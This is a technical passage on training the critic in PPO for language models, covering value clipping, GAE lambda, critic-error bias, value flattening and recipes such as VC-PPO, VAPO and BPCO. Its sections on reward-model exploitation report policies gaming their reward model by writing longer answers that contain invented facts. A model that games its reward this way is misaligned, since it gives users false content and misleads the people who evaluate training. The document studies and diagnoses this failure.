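Under clipping, the successes no longer push the prediction up, because it has passed 0.7. The failures still push it down at full strength, because their target is below 0.7. The average push becomes −0.075, and the prediction falls back to about 0.7. It can approach 0.9 only in the next batch, when 0.7 has become the stored value.

Starting errors in RLHF can be much larger, so the delay can be much longer than two batches. Huang and colleagues also start the critic as a copy of the reward model, whose output near the beginning of their sample summary is −4.87, while the final score is 0.65. If we ignore KL penalties, a critic that moved 0.2 per batch would need 28 batches to close that gap. Their run has about 1,950 batches, so the critic has time to recover. Until it does, the wrong values make the advantages less reliable and,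 at $\lambda_V$ below 1, enter the targets for earlier tokens.

Qi and colleagues limit the critic's predictions without using its past ones. They pass its output through a function that only returns values within the range of possible rewards. This rules out impossible values without limiting how far a single batch can correct a wrong prediction within that range.

### Evidence on value clipping

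The first careful tests used simulated robots and small networks. Engstrom and colleagues examined four details of OpenAI's code that PPO's published description omits or barely mentions: value clipping, reward scaling, network initialisation and a declining learning rate. They trained agents on two walking tasks with all 16 combinations, using five random seeds and a search over learning rates for each. They listed reward scaling, initialisation and the declining learning rate, but not value clipping, as each making a significant difference and being necessary for the highest rewards.

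The full set of details in OpenAI's code raised the average reward from 2,735 to 3,292 on one task and from 674 to 806 on the other. An implementer who copied the whole set would have seen this gain and had no reason to suspect that one component had no effect.

Andrychowicz and colleagues found that value clipping hurt performance at every threshold they tried, and they recommend leaving it out. They varied related settings at random and compared the best 5 percent of configurations, so one poor choice of another setting is unlikely to explain the result. But they tested on robot control tasks, with small networks and many passes over each batch. Network size and the number of passes determine how often the clip acts, and both are different in language model training, so the result may not carry over.

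The most direct test in language models is in *Back to Basics* (2024), a study of simpler alternatives to PPO in RLHF. It compared reward curves for PPO with and without clipping of both the policy and the critic, and found no meaningful difference in learning. The loss was clipped less than 5 percent of the time on average for every dataset and base model, which *Back to Basics* attributes to the policy changing slowly between batches. Because the test removed both clips together, a small benefit from one could have cancelled a small harm from the other, but a large effect of value clipping seems unlikely.

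Successful training recipes that include value clipping provide little evidence that it helps. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) clips the value loss in its PPO-max method, which stayed stable for 10,000 steps. But PPO-max also normalises and clips rewards, pretrains the critic and limits gradient size, any of which could account for the stability. Huang and colleagues train with value clipping at 0.2, and a GPT judge preferred their best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80 percent of the time. Their PPO ablation tested reward whitening, so it doesn't show whether value clipping helped.

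The evidence gives no good reason to expect value clipping to help in RLHF. With few updates per batch, it probably does little harm either, unless the critic starts far from the correct values or the reward scale is much larger than the clip range.

### What training libraries do

verl's critic loss nevertheless always clips values around the stored estimates, and the only way to switch clipping off in that function is to set a very wide range. According to the source comments, this loss comes from TRL, Hugging Face's training library; the GAE loop is also adapted from TRL's. verl also reports the fraction of tokens where the clipped error was larger than the unclipped error. A high fraction means that much of the batch has stopped training the critic, which is a useful warning when the critic is still far from its targets.

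According to an earlier version of verl's documentation, the critic makes as many passes as the policy by default. In the example configuration, this means four critic updates per batch, all on the same targets. OpenRLHF's targets have the same form.

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a computer terminal, using slime, a framework that generates new responses while it trains on earlier ones. They updated the critic before the policy, but based the advantages on the critic's values from before that update.

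Default settings for value clipping differ across general reinforcement learning libraries. OpenDILab sets the clip range to 0.2, while the PPO agent in TensorFlow's reinforcement-learning library leaves value clipping off, with a note that it could help with very deep networks. The comparison in *Back to Basics* found no such benefit for language models, which are very deep networks.

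## How critic errors change the language model

The critic affects the language model only through the advantage estimates. Some of its errors cancel on average, while others change which tokens the model learns to prefer.

### Which errors bias the policy

As before, $e(s) = V(s) - V^\pi(s)$ is the critic's error at a state, and it is zero after the end of the response. Using the critic's values instead of the true ones changes the TD error at token $t$ by $\gamma e(s_{t+1}) - e(s_t)$. Each later state's error therefore enters the GAE sum twice. The TD error for the token leading into $s_{t+k}$ adds it with weight $\gamma(\gamma\lambda_\pi)^{k-1}$, and the next TD error subtracts it with weight $(\gamma\lambda_\pi)^k$. The total error in the advantage estimate is

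$$-e(s_t) + \sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma(1-\lambda_\pi)(\gamma\lambda_\pi)^{k-1}\, e(s_{t+k}).$$

The first term is a baseline error, which cancels on average because it doesn't depend on the chosen token. The later errors depend on the states that follow the chosen token, so they can bias the update.

At $\lambda_\pi = 1$ the factor $1-\lambda_\pi$ is zero. Schulman and colleagues showed that the expected update is then correct however inaccurate the critic is, so critic errors affect only the noise. They also explained GAE as a change to the rewards. A token that leads into an overvalued state gets extra reward, and the next token's reward is reduced to offset it. At $\lambda_\pi = 1$ the two changes cancel completely. At $\lambda_\pi = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 1$, the reduction counts for 5 percent less than the extra reward, so 5 percent of the overvaluation remains.

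These remainders add up. With λ = 0.95, a critic that overvalues the next 50 states by 0.2 adds $0.2 \times (1 - 0.95^{50})$, or about 0.185, to the token's advantage. With λ = 0.9, which *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* used in most of its experiments, it adds about 0.199.

Suppose the policy chooses between two equally likely tokens, A and B, with true advantages of +0.05 and −0.05. The table gives the average advantage estimates at $\lambda_\pi = 0.95$ for different critic errors.

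| States the critic overvalues by 0.2 | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Token that gains probability on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.05 | −0.05 | A |
| The present state | −0.15 | −0.25 | A |
| The next 50 states after either token | +0.235 | +0.135 | A |
| The next 50 states after B only | +0.05 | +0.135 | B |

Critic errors can make the policy prefer the worse of two tokens only if the error after one token differs from the error after the other. A critic that overvalues every state equally still creates such a difference when one of the tokens ends the response, because no later state follows that token to be overvalued. If every state's value is 0.2 too high, writing another 20 tokens instead of stopping gains about 0.13 in estimated advantage. Uniform overvaluation therefore systematically favours longer answers, and uniform undervaluation favours shorter ones.

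Larger batches reduce noise but not the bias caused by critic errors. Schulman and colleagues considered bias more harmful than noise because it can lead training to a policy that is not even a local optimum, regardless of the number of samples.

### Normalisation and clipping

In practice, many PPO implementations depart from this calculation by normalising, or whitening, the advantages. *Secrets of RLHF* describes doing this within each minibatch, while the library presented in *OpenRLHF* (2024) uses statistics from the whole batch across all machines. Normalisation preserves the order of the advantages, so it can't correct the preference for B.

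Normalising the advantages can let a baseline error affect the size of the update. Suppose the advantages would have a standard deviation of 0.3 with a perfect critic, and independent critic errors add noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. The combined standard deviation is 0.5, so after normalisation the correct part of each advantage is 40 percent smaller than it would be with a perfect critic. The mean and standard deviation also depend on the sampled tokens, so baseline errors cancel only approximately, especially in small minibatches.

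Clipping matters from the second gradient step on a batch. Baseline errors cancel only if every token is pushed in proportion to its advantage, but PPO stops pushing a token once its probability ratio has moved far enough. A baseline error can also reverse the push. In the table, overvaluing the present state turns A's advantage from +0.05 to −0.15, so when the policy samples A, PPO lowers its probability by up to about 20 percent instead of raising it. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* that a baseline that is harmless in the expected gradient can still change the updates PPO makes on a finite batch.

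### The loop between policy and critic

A value target is the critic's prediction plus the advantage estimate, so the term $-e(s_t)$ cancels and the target's error is the sum over later states. At $\lambda_V = 0.95$, the target for the state just before the 50 overvalued ones is 0.185 too high, even if the critic's prediction for that state was correct. The same errors therefore push the policy towards the overvalued text and raise the predicted values of the states that lead to it.

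After the policy update, the next batch contains more of the text that the critic overvalues. The finished responses receive less reward than the critic predicted. At $\lambda_V = 1$, the critic trains directly on these lower returns, so the extra samples help correct the error. At lower $\lambda_V$, much of each target still consists of the critic's own high predictions, so the correction is slower.

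Undervalued text has the opposite problem. The policy writes it less often, so the critic sees fewer examples that could correct its pessimism.

The critic's errors can average zero over all possible texts but above zero over the texts the policy writes, because repeated policy updates gradually favour overvalued options. The maximum in Q-learning has a similar effect at once. Fujimoto and colleagues' experiment with the simulated hopping robot fits this account, because fast copying made the values diverge only when the policy was learning from the critic.

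### Critic error and reward-model exploitation

A policy can also get worse because the reward model is wrong. If the reward model gives high scores to long, confident falsehoods, a perfect critic will predict those high scores, and the policy will learn to write such falsehoods. Separate measurements can distinguish this from critic error.

| | Critic error | Reward-model exploitation |
|---|---|---|
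| Mismatch | Predicted return and the return the policy earns | Reward-model score and people's judgment |
| Measurement | Finish the same partial answer many times with the current policy, and compare the average return with the prediction | Have people or an independent judge compare finished answers, and check their ratings against the scores |
| Likely sign during training | The reward stalls or falls | The reward rises while people's ratings do not |

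The repeated continuations must use the same reward model and KL penalties as training, or the comparison mixes the two kinds of error. Li and colleagues sampled at least 128 continuations from each of 19 points in each of 64 responses, more than 155,000 in all. Because this measurement takes so much computation, it suits occasional checks better than continuous monitoring.

*Secrets of RLHF* gives an early example of reward-model exploitation. With a basic version of PPO, the reward rose and the training losses converged, but people and GPT-4 did not rate the answers as better. The answers became longer and more predictable. In the test pairs where the Chinese reward model disagreed most with people, the answer it preferred was notably longer and often contained invented facts.

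A critic that overvalues every state also favours longer answers, so length alone wouldn't have identified the cause. Rising reward combined with poor ratings suggests that the reward model is at fault. Critic errors may also be present, and the converged losses are no evidence against them, because a critic can have a low loss and still estimate values inaccurately.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports a different kind of failure, in which models suddenly refused to answer or wrote incomplete sentences, while responses became shorter and the reward dropped. A policy that exploits its reward model should score well, so the drop suggests a fault in the optimisation. The critic is one possible cause. A restart trick for critic training led to much higher reward, but training still tended to collapse after 10 to 20 iterations. Batches that were too large or too small also made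 training unstable, so the critic may not have been the only cause.

### Value flattening

Critic errors can matter even at $\lambda_\pi = 1$, because a critic that misses the turning points in an answer can't identify the tokens responsible for them. Li and colleagues found this when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with rewards of 0 or 1, no KL penalty, and $\lambda = 1$ for both policy and critic.

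When answers were continued repeatedly from different points, the success rate often changed sharply between neighbouring points, but the critic's predictions barely changed and sometimes moved in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues call this value flattening. As training went on, the critic became better at telling successful answers from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each answer. Bootstrapping can't have caused the flattening, because the value targets didn't include the critic's predictions.

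The same thing happened in FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding holes. With the training settings fixed, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew.

Li and colleagues offer two explanations. The first starts from the critic's loss. When the only reward $R$ comes at the end, every state in an answer has the same target, and the loss splits into two parts:

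$$\text{loss} = (\bar v - R)^2 + \text{variance of the predictions}.$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average prediction for the answer. The second part of the loss penalises any variation in the predictions within an answer. For a successful answer, predictions of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give a loss of 0.30, while a constant prediction of 0.5 gives 0.25.

This penalty doesn't make a flat critic the best overall. In the earlier example of the two cities, the true value is 0.5 after "It is", then 1 after "Canberra" or 0 after "Sydney". Over both answers, the true values have an average squared error of 0.125, compared with 0.25 for a constant 0.5. The varying predictions incur the penalty but fit each answer's outcome much better on average. With enough data and a flexible enough critic, ordinary regression should therefore find the true values. The penalty may still matter in practice, because one answer's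 reward gives no information about where in the text its expected reward changed.

The second explanation is that updates spread through shared parameters. Li and colleagues found that neighbouring states have similar internal representations and gradients, so training on every token repeats almost the same update many times, which can pull the predictions for neighbouring states together.

Their remedy, sparse proximal policy optimisation (SP³O), trains the critic on only three states per response, at 30, 60 and 90 percent of its length. Responses of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth, at 95 percent. The policy update still uses a prediction at every token. Li and colleagues removed each response's average to compare only the shape of the predictions. They found that SP³O reduced the critic's squared error by 36, 11 and 21 percent at the 30, 60 and 90 percent points, respectively.

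The policies improved too. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic and compares each answer's reward with the average reward for answers to the same prompt.

| Starting model | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |

The evidence that the remedy works is stronger than the evidence for either explanation. With three randomly placed states, the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 36.6 percent accuracy, slightly below ordinary PPO, even though random placement reduces the number of penalised predictions just as much. Random positions in a long answer are also usually far apart, so repeated updates from close neighbours can't easily explain the failure. Training on four or eight states worked nearly as well as three, but 16 did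 little better than every token. Coverage near the end also mattered, since without the fourth state accuracy was 44.1 percent and the rate of repetitive output rose from 1.1 to 18.3 percent.

### Values from similar partial answers

Chen and colleagues, whose critics also gave nearly constant predictions, propose estimating values from other answers to the same prompt. Their first method, Numca, uses the numbers in a mathematical solution as milestones. It groups partial answers that have reached the same set of numbers and averages the final rewards in each group.

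The more general method, Hista, compares the language model's internal representations of partial answers and averages the final rewards of the nearest ones, giving closer matches more weight. Neither method trains a critic or generates extra answers.

Chen and colleagues tested both on their State Value Estimation Benchmark, which covers five kinds of reasoning task. The table gives the mean absolute error on three of them for a 3-billion-parameter policy, measured against the average of 20 continuations.

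| Estimate | Number-heavy mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward of 40 answers | 0.175 | 0.215 | 0.157 |
| PPO critic, tested on its training data | 0.159 | 0.198 | 0.144 |
| Numca | 0.132 | 0.217 | 0.154 |
| Hista | 0.142 | 0.173 | 0.119 |
| Two new continuations from the same state | 0.133 | 0.188 | 0.113 |

Numca did best where answers contain many numbers but had little advantage elsewhere. Hista was about as accurate as running two new continuations from every state.

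The policy improved less than the value estimates did. Chen and colleagues added Hista to DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, and trained five Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Average mathematics scores rose by 0.5 to 1.6 points for these models but fell by 0.4 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

### Critics that reason before predicting

An ordinary critic reads a partial answer and estimates its value in a single pass, which allows only a fixed number of computational steps. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that this may be too few, for example when the critic must predict whether a half-finished proof will succeed. Their argument from complexity theory shows only that some value functions need more steps than a single pass allows, so they also ran an experiment.

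Shan and colleagues trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of one frozen policy, using ten random seeds for each size. The larger critics were hardly more accurate, and results at every size varied sharply with the seed. They then trained generative critics, which write out their reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. The prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward. The generative critics had lower errors than the ordinary ones at every size, and their errors fell as size increased.

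For the policy, how the critic ranks continuations matters more than its absolute accuracy, since an error shared by all continuations doesn't bias the choice between them. Shan and colleagues had both kinds of critic choose the best of several possible next segments. With two candidates, the ordinary critic was right 60 percent of the time and the generative critic 71 percent. With eight, the ordinary critic was right 20 percent of the time and the generative critic 33 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing.

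The critic also needs information about the policy that will finish the answer. When Shan and colleagues gave this information to GPT-5, a much stronger model, its mean squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.164 without it. Their trained 8-billion-parameter critic reached 0.051. A strong solver may be able to recover from a poor start that the actual policy would fail to finish.

In full training, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9 percent with the generative critic, compared with 50.4 percent with an ordinary pretrained critic. Each training iteration with the generative critic took about 2.1 times as much computation as one of standard PPO.

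### Several small critics

Averaging the estimates of several critics can cancel their individual errors but not the errors they share. If two critics' errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $c$, the error of their average has variance $\sigma^2(1+c)/2$. Averaging therefore halves the variance if the errors are independent ($c=0$) and doesn't reduce it if they are identical ($c=1$).

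Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, used two 0.6-billion-parameter critics to guide an 8-billion-parameter policy. Averaging the critics' predictions helped little because both started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, which made their predictions almost identical. In older reinforcement-learning systems, critics usually start from different random weights, so their errors are more varied.

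Their solution trains both critics on every prompt but divides the answers to each prompt between them. This made the critics' predictions differ more and improved the policy. With two small critics, the full method beat standard PPO by more than 6 percent for a 4-billion-parameter policy and by about 3 percent for 8- and 14-billion-parameter ones. It also reduced peak memory by 20 percent.

Liu and colleagues also use disagreement between critics as a signal. When updating the policy, they skip the states where the critics agree most, reasoning that the policy has little left to learn from them. In one test that reused data heavily, skipping 20 percent of states improved the score by about 6 points. But agreement is weak evidence of accuracy when critics have similar origins, because critics that share an error also agree.

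A more cautious method takes the lowest of several critics' predictions. *DVPO* (2025) argues that this discards optimistic signals and harms generalisation. The formula for policy bias suggests that, when $\lambda_\pi$ is below 1, lowering values wherever the critics disagree could harm generalisation by pushing the policy away from unfamiliar continuations, including good ones.

### How far the results apply to human feedback

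Most direct measurements of critic error come from tasks with verifiable rewards.

| Work | Reward | Evidence about the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Verifiable | Predictions compared with repeated continuations |
| Chen and colleagues | Verifiable | Predictions compared with repeated continuations |
| Shan and colleagues | Verifiable | Predictions compared with repeated continuations |
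| Liu and colleagues | Verifiable | Disagreement between critics, and policy accuracy |
| *Secrets of RLHF* | Preference model | Training curves and ratings of answers |
| *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* | Preference model | Training failures and a critic restart |

*BiasGRPO* (2026) says that critics can be unreliable in nuanced tasks such as reducing social bias, but cites earlier work for this.

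In the main recent experiment with a learned reward model, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (*VRPO*, 2025) trained a customer-service assistant on multi-turn conversations, using a reward model that made frequent mistakes. Their method, VRPO, changes only the critic. It limits how much information about the text the critic can use, and adds training losses from a frozen language-model component to keep the critic sensitive to important words.

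Under PPO and GRPO, responses grew much longer and performance collapsed. With VRPO, the average response stayed at 94 to 95 tokens and task completion rose from 72.1 to 75.9 percent. At the end of training, VRPO averaged 83.8 percent across three measures of conversation quality, compared with 40.1 percent for PPO and 36.2 percent for GRPO.

GRPO has no critic, so critic error can't explain its collapse. Zhu and colleagues attribute the longer responses to exploitation of the reward model. It is less clear how a better critic could prevent this, because a perfectly accurate critic would predict the reward model's mistakes too. At $\lambda_\pi = 1$, no critic can change the expected direction of the first update on a batch. VRPO's critic may have helped by reducing noise or slowing the policy's drift. At a lower $\lambda_\pi$, it could also have introduced a useful bias if it failed to learn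 that the reward model gives longer responses higher scores. Zhu and colleagues evaluated their critics by explained variance and by error against bootstrapped targets, which can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The formula for policy bias holds for any reward, including a preference score with KL penalties, but the measured sizes of critic errors may not carry over to preference scores. One wrong step can ruin a mathematical solution, whereas a chat answer's expected score may change more gradually, so a flat critic would miss less variation. KL penalties also give the states in an answer slightly different targets, so the variance identity no longer holds exactly. But preference scores have no fixed range, so a critic's errors can be much larger than they could be for a success rate between 0 and 1. Researchers could measure these effects without new human ratings by scoring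 repeated continuations with the reward model.

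## Choosing how much of the target comes from observed reward

Raising λ towards 1 reduces the effect of critic errors on both the value targets and the policy's advantages. Even at the common default of 0.95, an ordinary response is long enough that the observed reward gets almost no weight.

### How the final reward fades with distance

Suppose a response earns a single reward $R$ at its last token and $\gamma$ is 1. The value target is then a weighted average of the critic's stored predictions for later states and the reward itself:

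$$\text{target}_t = (1-\lambda_V)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda_V^{\,k-1}\,V_{\text{old}}(s_{t+k}) \;+\; \lambda_V^{\,T-t} R .$$

The weights add up to 1, and the reward's share shrinks by a factor of $\lambda_V$ with every token of distance.

| Tokens before the end | Reward's weight at λ = 0.95 | At λ = 0.99 | At λ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 0.007 | 0.61 |
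| 5,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻²² | 0.007 |

With $\lambda = 0.95$, half of the target comes from the predictions for the next 14 tokens. The reward's direct weight in the policy's advantages shrinks in the same way, at a rate set by $\lambda_\pi$.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) traces the default λ of 0.95 to work on simulated robots and Atari games. In those tasks, rewards arrive throughout an episode and their total varies a lot, so reducing variance is worth some bias. A language model usually gets one score at the end, often within a known range, so the case for 0.95 is much weaker.

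### Why PPO's responses collapsed

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance applied standard PPO to long chains of thought, the working a model writes out before it answers. Accuracy fell from the start of training and responses became much shorter. The reward came from an automatic check of the final answer, which was unlikely to favour short responses, so the team examined the advantages. They found that the advantages were more positively biased for tokens nearer the beginning of the response.

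Yuan and colleagues blamed the critic's starting point. Their critic began as a copy of a reward model, which had learned to score only finished responses and tended to give lower scores to less complete ones. Its predictions therefore rose along the response, making the TD errors too high. If the predictions rise by 0.01 per token, this adds about 0.2 to the advantage of a token far from the end at $\lambda_\pi = 0.95$, but only 0.045 when five TD errors remain. They said this led the policy to favour early tokens and shorten its responses. Whitening can make the effect worse by turning the smaller advantages of late tokens negative.

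Training should have corrected the critic, but its targets also used λ = 0.95. The final reward therefore had little effect on the targets for early tokens, where the predictions were worst.

### Separate settings for the critic and the policy

Their method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), changes both the critic's starting point and its targets. Before PPO begins, the critic trains on responses from a frozen policy, with the observed return as its target. Its loss fell quickly at first, as it learned the range of the rewards, and then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues think that in the slower phase the critic was learning which tokens help. After 100 steps of PPO, accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, was 20.6 percent with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 percent with 100 and 25.1 percent with 150. They suspect that the critic overfitted during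 the longest pretraining.

VC-PPO also sets $\lambda_V$ to 1 while keeping $\lambda_\pi$ at 0.95. The software runs the GAE calculation twice on the same rewards and stored values, once with each setting. At $\lambda_V = 1$ the value target is the observed return, so the critic learns by ordinary regression. $\lambda_\pi$ can still be set freely, because the advantages come from the other calculation. In the earlier Canberra example, the token "It" would have a value target of 0.7 and an advantage of about +0.17 at $\lambda_\pi = 0.95$.

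A distant reward can still influence such an advantage through the critic. If answers that contain a certain step usually succeed, training the critic at $\lambda_V = 1$ raises its prediction after that step, however far away the reward is. The token that completes the step then gets a positive TD error. This only works if the critic detects the step, and the flat predictions in the previous section show that it may not.

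Yuan and colleagues also argue that an arbitrary critic adds no bias to the policy update. Their derivation shows this only for the subtracted baseline, not for the later predictions that enter the advantages when $\lambda_\pi$ is below 1.

### What the VC-PPO ablations isolate

The main comparison used a model with 32 billion parameters and a context of 8,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on a single attempt.

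| Method | AIME | GPQA (science questions) | Codeforces (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5.6 | 38.7 | 7.3 |
| VC-PPO without separate λ | 29.4 | 46.9 | 9.9 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 48.6 | 11.4 |

With a 16,000-token context, VC-PPO reached 48.8 percent on AIME.

The middle row probably doesn't measure the harm done by a bootstrapped critic. Its AIME and GPQA scores are identical to those of a run in another test, which kept $\lambda_V$ at 1 and varied only $\lambda_\pi$.

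| $\lambda_\pi$ | AIME |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1 | 29.4 |

The matching run uses $\lambda_\pi = 1$, so the 12-point drop most likely comes from removing bootstrapping from the policy's advantages. The published table also has no row for VC-PPO without pretraining. The jump from 5.6 to 41.9 is strong evidence for the two changes together but gives little idea of how much $\lambda_V = 1$ contributes.

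### Matching λ to the length of the response

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from ByteDance, keeps the pretrained critic and $\lambda_V = 1$ but makes $\lambda_\pi$ depend on the length of each response. The weights in the GAE sum, $1, \lambda_\pi, \lambda_\pi^2$ and so on, add up to about $1/(1-\lambda_\pi)$. This is roughly how many tokens ahead the estimate looks, which is 20 at 0.95 whether the response has 200 tokens or 20,000. The new rule makes it a fixed multiple α of the response length $L$:

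$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda_\pi} = \alpha L, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda_\pi = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

The final reward's weight in the first token's advantage is then

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}\Big)^{L} \approx e^{-1/\alpha},$$

which hardly depends on length. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, give the general form. When a fraction $f$ of the response remains, the weight is about $e^{-f/\alpha}$.

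| α | $\lambda_\pi$ for 1,000 tokens | $\lambda_\pi$ for 10,000 tokens | Reward's weight at the first token | Reward's weight halfway through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.9998 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 0.9993 | 0.99993 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

The choice of α therefore matters a lot. *VAPO* used 0.05, so its rule mainly widened the look-ahead, from 20 tokens to 500 in a 10,000-token response. The final reward still had almost no direct weight at the start of a response. Later systems used much larger values. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 1.5 with $\lambda_V = 1$. GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, was trained partly with this method.

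A small α is a poor choice for short chat answers. At α = 0.05, any response under 400 tokens gets a $\lambda_\pi$ below the old default of 0.95, and a 100-token response gets 0.8. At 20 tokens or fewer, the formula gives zero or a negative number, so an implementation needs a lower limit on $\lambda_\pi$.

The full *VAPO* system scored 60.4 percent on AIME 2024 with a 32-billion-parameter model, and three repeated runs all peaked between 60 and 61. Its ablations removed one component at a time.

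| System | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 60 |
| Without length-adaptive $\lambda_\pi$ | 45 |
| Without separate λ for policy and critic | 33 |
| Without critic pretraining | 11 |
| Standard PPO | 5 |

The score drops by between 5 and 14 points when any one of four other changes is removed. These changes affect policy clipping, the weighting of long responses, imitation of correct answers and the number of answers per prompt. All seven drops add up to 123 points, more than twice the system's 55-point gain over PPO. The components must therefore depend on one another, so none of these numbers measures a component's separate contribution.

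The run without pretraining presumably kept $\lambda_V$ at 1, yet it collapsed in the same way as standard PPO, so unbiased targets alone did not make up for the critic's bad starting point. Policy updates made while the critic is still learning can do lasting damage.

### Best Practice Critic Optimization

Qi and colleagues developed their recipe, Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO), one change at a time on the 1,460 solvable mathematics problems described earlier. Each run lasted 1,500 batches of 1,024 responses. They also tracked accuracy on AIME 2025, because a model can fit such a small training set and get worse elsewhere.

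They started with verl's PPO at λ = 1 for both networks. The training reward rose and then collapsed, even though nothing bootstraps at this setting. The collapse came from PPO's limit on the probability ratio. With a limit of 20 percent, a token with probability 0.5 can move by 0.1 before clipping acts, but a token with probability 0.001 can move by only 0.0002. Switching to Divergence PPO (DPPO), which instead limits the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, made training stable.

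Lowering λ to 0.99 for both networks made training unstable again. Qi and colleagues kept this setting to stress-test the next changes, since critic errors could now affect both the policy and the value targets.

The critic had been predicting values outside the possible range of 0 to 1. The bounding function mentioned earlier is a scaled arctangent of the output layer's raw value $z$:

$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\Big(\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi \arctan z\Big).$$

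With this bound in place, the training reward approached 1. The bound resembles the truncation that Chen, Clarke and Maguluri applied to target networks.

The next change set $\lambda_V$ to 1 and left $\lambda_\pi$ at 0.99. The training reward became steadier and rose faster. Only the critic's target changed, so this result is cleaner evidence against bootstrapping the critic than the VC-PPO ablation is. However, it comes from one small model and one small set of problems.

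### How explained variance can mislead

The same comparison exposed a problem with a common measure of critic quality. Explained variance is

$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(\text{target}_t - V(s_t))}{\text{Var}(\text{target}_t)} .$$

It equals 1 for a critic that matches its targets perfectly and 0 for one that does no better than a constant prediction. The critic therefore looked excellent during the unstable training described earlier, when its scores were near 1.

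In an invented example, half of all responses succeed, and the critic predicts 0.2 throughout half of the responses and 0.8 throughout the others. A thousand tokens before the end, the targets at $\lambda_V = 0.99$ are also nearly 0.2 and 0.8, because they consist almost entirely of the critic's predictions for later tokens. The critic therefore matches its targets whether or not its predictions are related to success.

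| What the predictions of 0.2 and 0.8 represent | Explained variance against bootstrapped targets | Explained variance against outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| The true success rates | About 1 | 0.36 |
| A feature unrelated to success | About 1 | −0.36 |

In the second row, subtracting the critic's prediction from the outcome adds noise instead of removing it. Training on the bootstrapped targets would barely change the predictions, because their errors against those targets are already close to zero. Comparing the predictions with the observed outcomes shows the fault immediately.

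*Le Critique* points out that the outcome minus the prediction is exactly the advantage at $\lambda_\pi = 1$. When outcomes are the target, explained variance is therefore also the share of the advantages' variance that the critic removes. *EVPO* (2026) reports that the sign of explained variance reliably predicts whether a critic helps or hurts training.

Even a perfect critic may not score close to 1 on this measure, as the first row of the table shows, because the outcome still depends on tokens that the policy has not yet generated. Scores therefore tend to rise towards the end of a response, and a fair comparison between critics uses the same positions and the same policy.

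A more accurate critic doesn't guarantee a better policy either. Wei and colleagues compared a critic that could see the reference answer and solution with one that could not. After 100 training steps, the first explained 97% of the variance in outcomes at the last token, and the second explained 53%. Near the start of the response, the two were almost identical, and the resulting policies differed by at most 0.3 points on the average of five mathematics benchmarks. The extra accuracy probably came too late in the response to affect many decisions.

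### Raw advantages and wider tests

With Monte Carlo targets, Qi and colleagues stopped normalising the policy's advantages. As a policy approaches perfect reward, its advantages and updates should shrink. But dividing by a standard deviation of 0.05 multiplies the remaining advantages, including their noise, by 20. Subtracting the batch average can also turn a small positive advantage negative. Raw advantages gave a similar training reward and better accuracy on AIME 2025.

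They then gave the critic, but not the policy, the reference answer to each problem. The prompt already determines this answer, so showing it to the critic doesn't change the true values but makes them easier to predict. Training reward and accuracy on AIME 2025 both rose faster, but accuracy also started to fall sooner, which suggests overfitting.

The last change was to $\lambda_\pi$, in runs without the reference answer. Runs with $\lambda_\pi$ fixed at 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but their AIME accuracy peaked early and then fell. Runs with $\lambda_\pi = 1$ avoided the fall but learned more slowly. The best compromise was the length-adaptive rule with α = 0.4, which gives the final reward a weight of about 0.08 at the first token.

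In the wider tests, Qi and colleagues compared BPCO with a strong critic-based baseline. Both used DPPO, Monte Carlo value targets and length-adaptive $\lambda_\pi$, so the difference in their results measures only the combined effect of bounded predictions and raw advantages.

| Test | Result for BPCO against the critic-based baseline |
|---|---|
| 1.5-billion-parameter model, 40,300 mathematics problems | Higher reward, AIME accuracy and explained variance against outcomes |
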